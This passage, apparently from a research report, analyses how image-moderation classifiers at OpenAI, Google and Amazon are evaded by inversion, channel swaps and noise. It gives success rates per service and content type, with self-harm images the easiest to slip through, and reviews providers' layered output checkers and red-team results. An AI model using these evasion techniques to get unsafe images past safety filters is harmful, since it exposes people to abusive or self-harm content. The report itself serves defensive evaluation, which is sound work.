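For salt-and-pepper noise, the same calculation gives 312 + 15 = 327 images. OpenAI's service changed its decision slightly less often than Google's, but it had missed 88 images at the start, so its limit is higher, at 365.

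Combining the services helps against inversion because they have different weaknesses. Inversion made Amazon stop flagging 423 images. Google missed at most 77 images in total, so it must still have flagged at least 346 of those 423. An operator relying on Amazon alone would catch many more inverted images by adding either of the other services.

An operator who already uses Google has no such guarantee, because the limit of 77 is Google's own. The actual number of inverted images that pass all three services could be much lower. It would be about 6 if the services' misses were independent and each service missed as many inverted images as its limit allows.

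Salt-and-pepper noise weakened all three services, so the best one offers much less protection. Under the same assumptions, about 57 noisy images would pass. The true number is probably higher, because an image that loses its most telling details to heavy noise is likely to be hard for every detector.

An attacker can also try several alterations on the same picture. Across the original and the three fixed alterations, at most 96 of the 1,000 images could get past the combination in at least one version. This limit is the sum of the 15 originals that Google missed and the 62, 11 and 8 images on which the alterations changed Google's decision.

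An operator could get a better guarantee against inverted images from one service than from three. Inverting a picture twice restores the original, so the operator could submit each picture with its negative and withhold the picture if the service flags either. Amazon would then miss at most 38 of the inverted images, the number it missed before they were inverted, and Google at most 15. This doubles the number of queries and works only for reversible alterations that the operator has anticipated. It would not work for noise, which destroys information.

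The comparison covered only pornographic images, so it does not measure how many safe images the three services together would block. Its results may also not apply to generated images. OpenAI's service flagged 91 percent of the unaltered images in this comparison but only 4 percent of the unsafe generated images in the test by Jin and colleagues, which covered many kinds of content besides pornography.

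### Other content and stronger alterations

Alecci and colleagues tested other kinds of content only on OpenAI's service, which is free to use. They took 3,010 images in the sexual, violent and self-harm categories from Qu and colleagues' benchmark, and the service flagged 704. After inversion, it classified 34.7 percent of those flagged images as safe, about four times the rate for the LSPD images. Grayscale and swapped channels each worked on about 16 or 17 percent.

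Self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service, followed by sexual and then violent ones. A combination of the three services would also have the least redundancy for self-harm, because only OpenAI and Amazon have a category for it. Google's five categories are adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content.

The audit also included 11,605 memes from a collection built to test hate detection. OpenAI's service flagged 1,337 of them, and inversion made it judge 21.5 percent of those safe. These figures probably reveal little about hate detection because, according to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image without a transcript. The service presumably flagged most of the 1,337 for other reasons, such as violence.

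In a final test, the researchers set no similarity limit and looked for the weakest alteration that changed OpenAI's decision on each LSPD image. Random noise changed the decision on every flagged image at some tested strength, and salt-and-pepper noise did so on all but 0.4 percent. Blurring failed on 11 to 14 percent. For both kinds of noise, the median strength needed was about 40 percent of the maximum tested. Success at the highest strengths means little, because an unrecognizable picture is no longer harmful.

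Alecci and colleagues conclude that operators should combine several signals rather than rely on any one of these services, but they did not test a combination. Their attacker also edits a finished picture before uploading it, as on a social network, whereas a user of a hosted image generator cannot edit the picture before the output check.

### Which providers use several output checkers

Companies that run image generators often describe their safeguards as layered. Usually some layers work before the generator produces the picture and others work after. They stop many harmful requests, but they are not an ensemble of output detectors. If an altered picture reaches the last stage, only the detectors that examine the finished picture can stop it.

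OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives one of the more detailed accounts of using several detectors at the output stage. It describes a combination of classifiers and a reasoning monitor for GPT-4o's image generation. One classifier, from the child-safety organization Thorn, is meant to detect abuse material that is not yet in any database. OpenAI's own moderation classifier also blocks sexual content involving minors. Different organizations built these two classifiers for different tasks, so they may well have different weaknesses. For most other kinds of content, OpenAI describes only the reasoning monitor at the output stage.

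OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a similar combination for generated video. The system also checks audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. Altering the pixels does not change the audio, so a transcript check can still catch a video whose frames fool the visual detectors if the speech itself breaks the rules.

OpenAI's later documents for still images describe a single output checker. In the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), one reasoning monitor examines both the input and the finished picture. It also applies a separate policy on biological weapons, which adds coverage but no second detector. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the same arrangement. OpenAI may still run the specialized classifiers, since neither document states that it removed them.

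In a description of its FLUX.2 image generator, quoted in the post *Flux 2 character consistency is so damn good!*, Black Forest Labs disclosed that it uses detectors from different makers. For the hosted "pro" version, the company applies multiple filters to prompts, uploaded images and outputs. To block child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, it uses both its own filters and ones from outside suppliers, including the moderation company Hive. The quoted passage does not explain how the company combines the filters' decisions.

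Other providers describe their detectors mainly by the content they cover. Microsoft says its Azure content filter runs prompts and outputs through an "ensemble of classification models". The main models rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four levels of severity. If each model covers a different category, only one is designed to catch sexual images.

Google Cloud publishes the numerical codes that its image service returns when a filter blocks something. Two codes apply to sexual content in a finished picture, but only one applies to violence. Google Cloud does not specify whether the two sexual-content codes belong to two detectors, two thresholds on one detector, or two rules within the sexual category.

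Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) mention only "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering".

Amazon describes its decision rule unusually clearly. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas*, a service document from 2025, the system filters the prompt, generates a picture, applies further "output moderation and filters", and returns the picture only if no filter is triggered. This is an any-flag rule, but the document doesn't give the number or type of output filters. AWS's *Nova Canvas* page lists September 30, 2026 as the generator's end-of-life date.

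### What the published tests measure

OpenAI tested the safeguards on GPT-4o's image generation with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Prompt and output blocking together let through a policy violation in 4.5 percent of conversations written by outside testers. Adding the chat model's own refusals lowered this to 2.9 percent, but raised the share of acceptable requests that the system refused from 5.9 to 14.4 percent.

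The results for Images 2.0 are more informative because OpenAI also published how often two layers missed the same picture. An automated grader judged each generated picture ten times and decided by consensus whether it violated the policy. OpenAI then recorded whether the prompt check, the output monitor or both would have caught it. The tests covered the standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws. The last row of the table is calculated from the published numbers.

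| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that violated the policy | 685 | 464 |
| Output monitor missed | 87 | 107 |
| Prompt check missed | 156 | 242 |
| Both missed | 27 | 58 |
| Joint misses expected if independent | 20 | 56 |

In standard mode, the layers jointly missed about a third more pictures than they would have if their errors were independent. In thinking mode, the number of joint misses was close to what independent errors would produce. The prompt check reduced the share of violating pictures that got through from 12.7 to 3.9 percent in standard mode, and from 23.1 to 12.5 percent in thinking mode.

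The prompt check and the output monitor work from different evidence, so two detectors that examine the same picture would probably overlap more than these two do. The figures may also be too favorable, because a violation that both the grader and the monitor miss is not counted.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI published only the result for the whole system, so outsiders can no longer calculate the overlap. With the Sunburst version of the model, 1.09 percent of the adversarial prompts led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen. The model often responded to a forbidden request with a harmless picture, so this low average does not reflect the large differences between categories. Of the requests that did not end in a harmless picture, the safeguards stopped 99 percent of the sexual ones and 78 percent of those involving crime and other wrongdoing.

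The Sora 2 test isolates the safeguards better because OpenAI generated the videos with a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The share of unsafe videos stopped at the output stage ranged from 95.1 percent for violence and gore to 99.7 percent for self-harm. OpenAI did not break these figures down by detector, so they do not show how much a second detector adds.

Other companies published less detail. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) mentions a range of adversarial tests and describes the results as broadly consistent with the previous version's, but gives no numbers. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators found more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities in the FLUX.2 models. Because this is a single figure for a family of models, it doesn't show what each output filter contributes.

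A limited search found no provider that has published a test in which an attacker alters pixels to fool several of its output checkers at once. Providers' choice of tests is understandable, because adversarial prompts are the more obvious threat to a hosted generator.

### What outsiders cannot determine

An audit like that of Alecci and colleagues records a service's decisions, but different designs can produce the same decisions. OpenAI describes omni-moderation as built on GPT-4o, while Amazon and Google have not disclosed enough to identify their architectures. Amazon's weakness to inverted colors might come from its network, from training data with few color-inverted images, or from how it prepares images before classifying them. Any of the three services might itself be an ensemble.

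Services that produce similar results may still have different designs. All three services did poorly on noisy pictures, but this may be because they rely on similar features or because the noise obscured too much of the picture. To tell which, an auditor would need to know each service's encoder and training images. A provider can also replace a model without notice, so an old audit may no longer apply.

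Without this information, operators can still measure how much the services' misses overlap on particular alterations by sending the same altered pictures to every service and counting those that all of them miss. The result would not extend to an adaptive attacker. Visible refusals also give such an attacker information about the combined decision, especially when they include the category of content and the stage at which a filter blocked it, as they do at Google Cloud.
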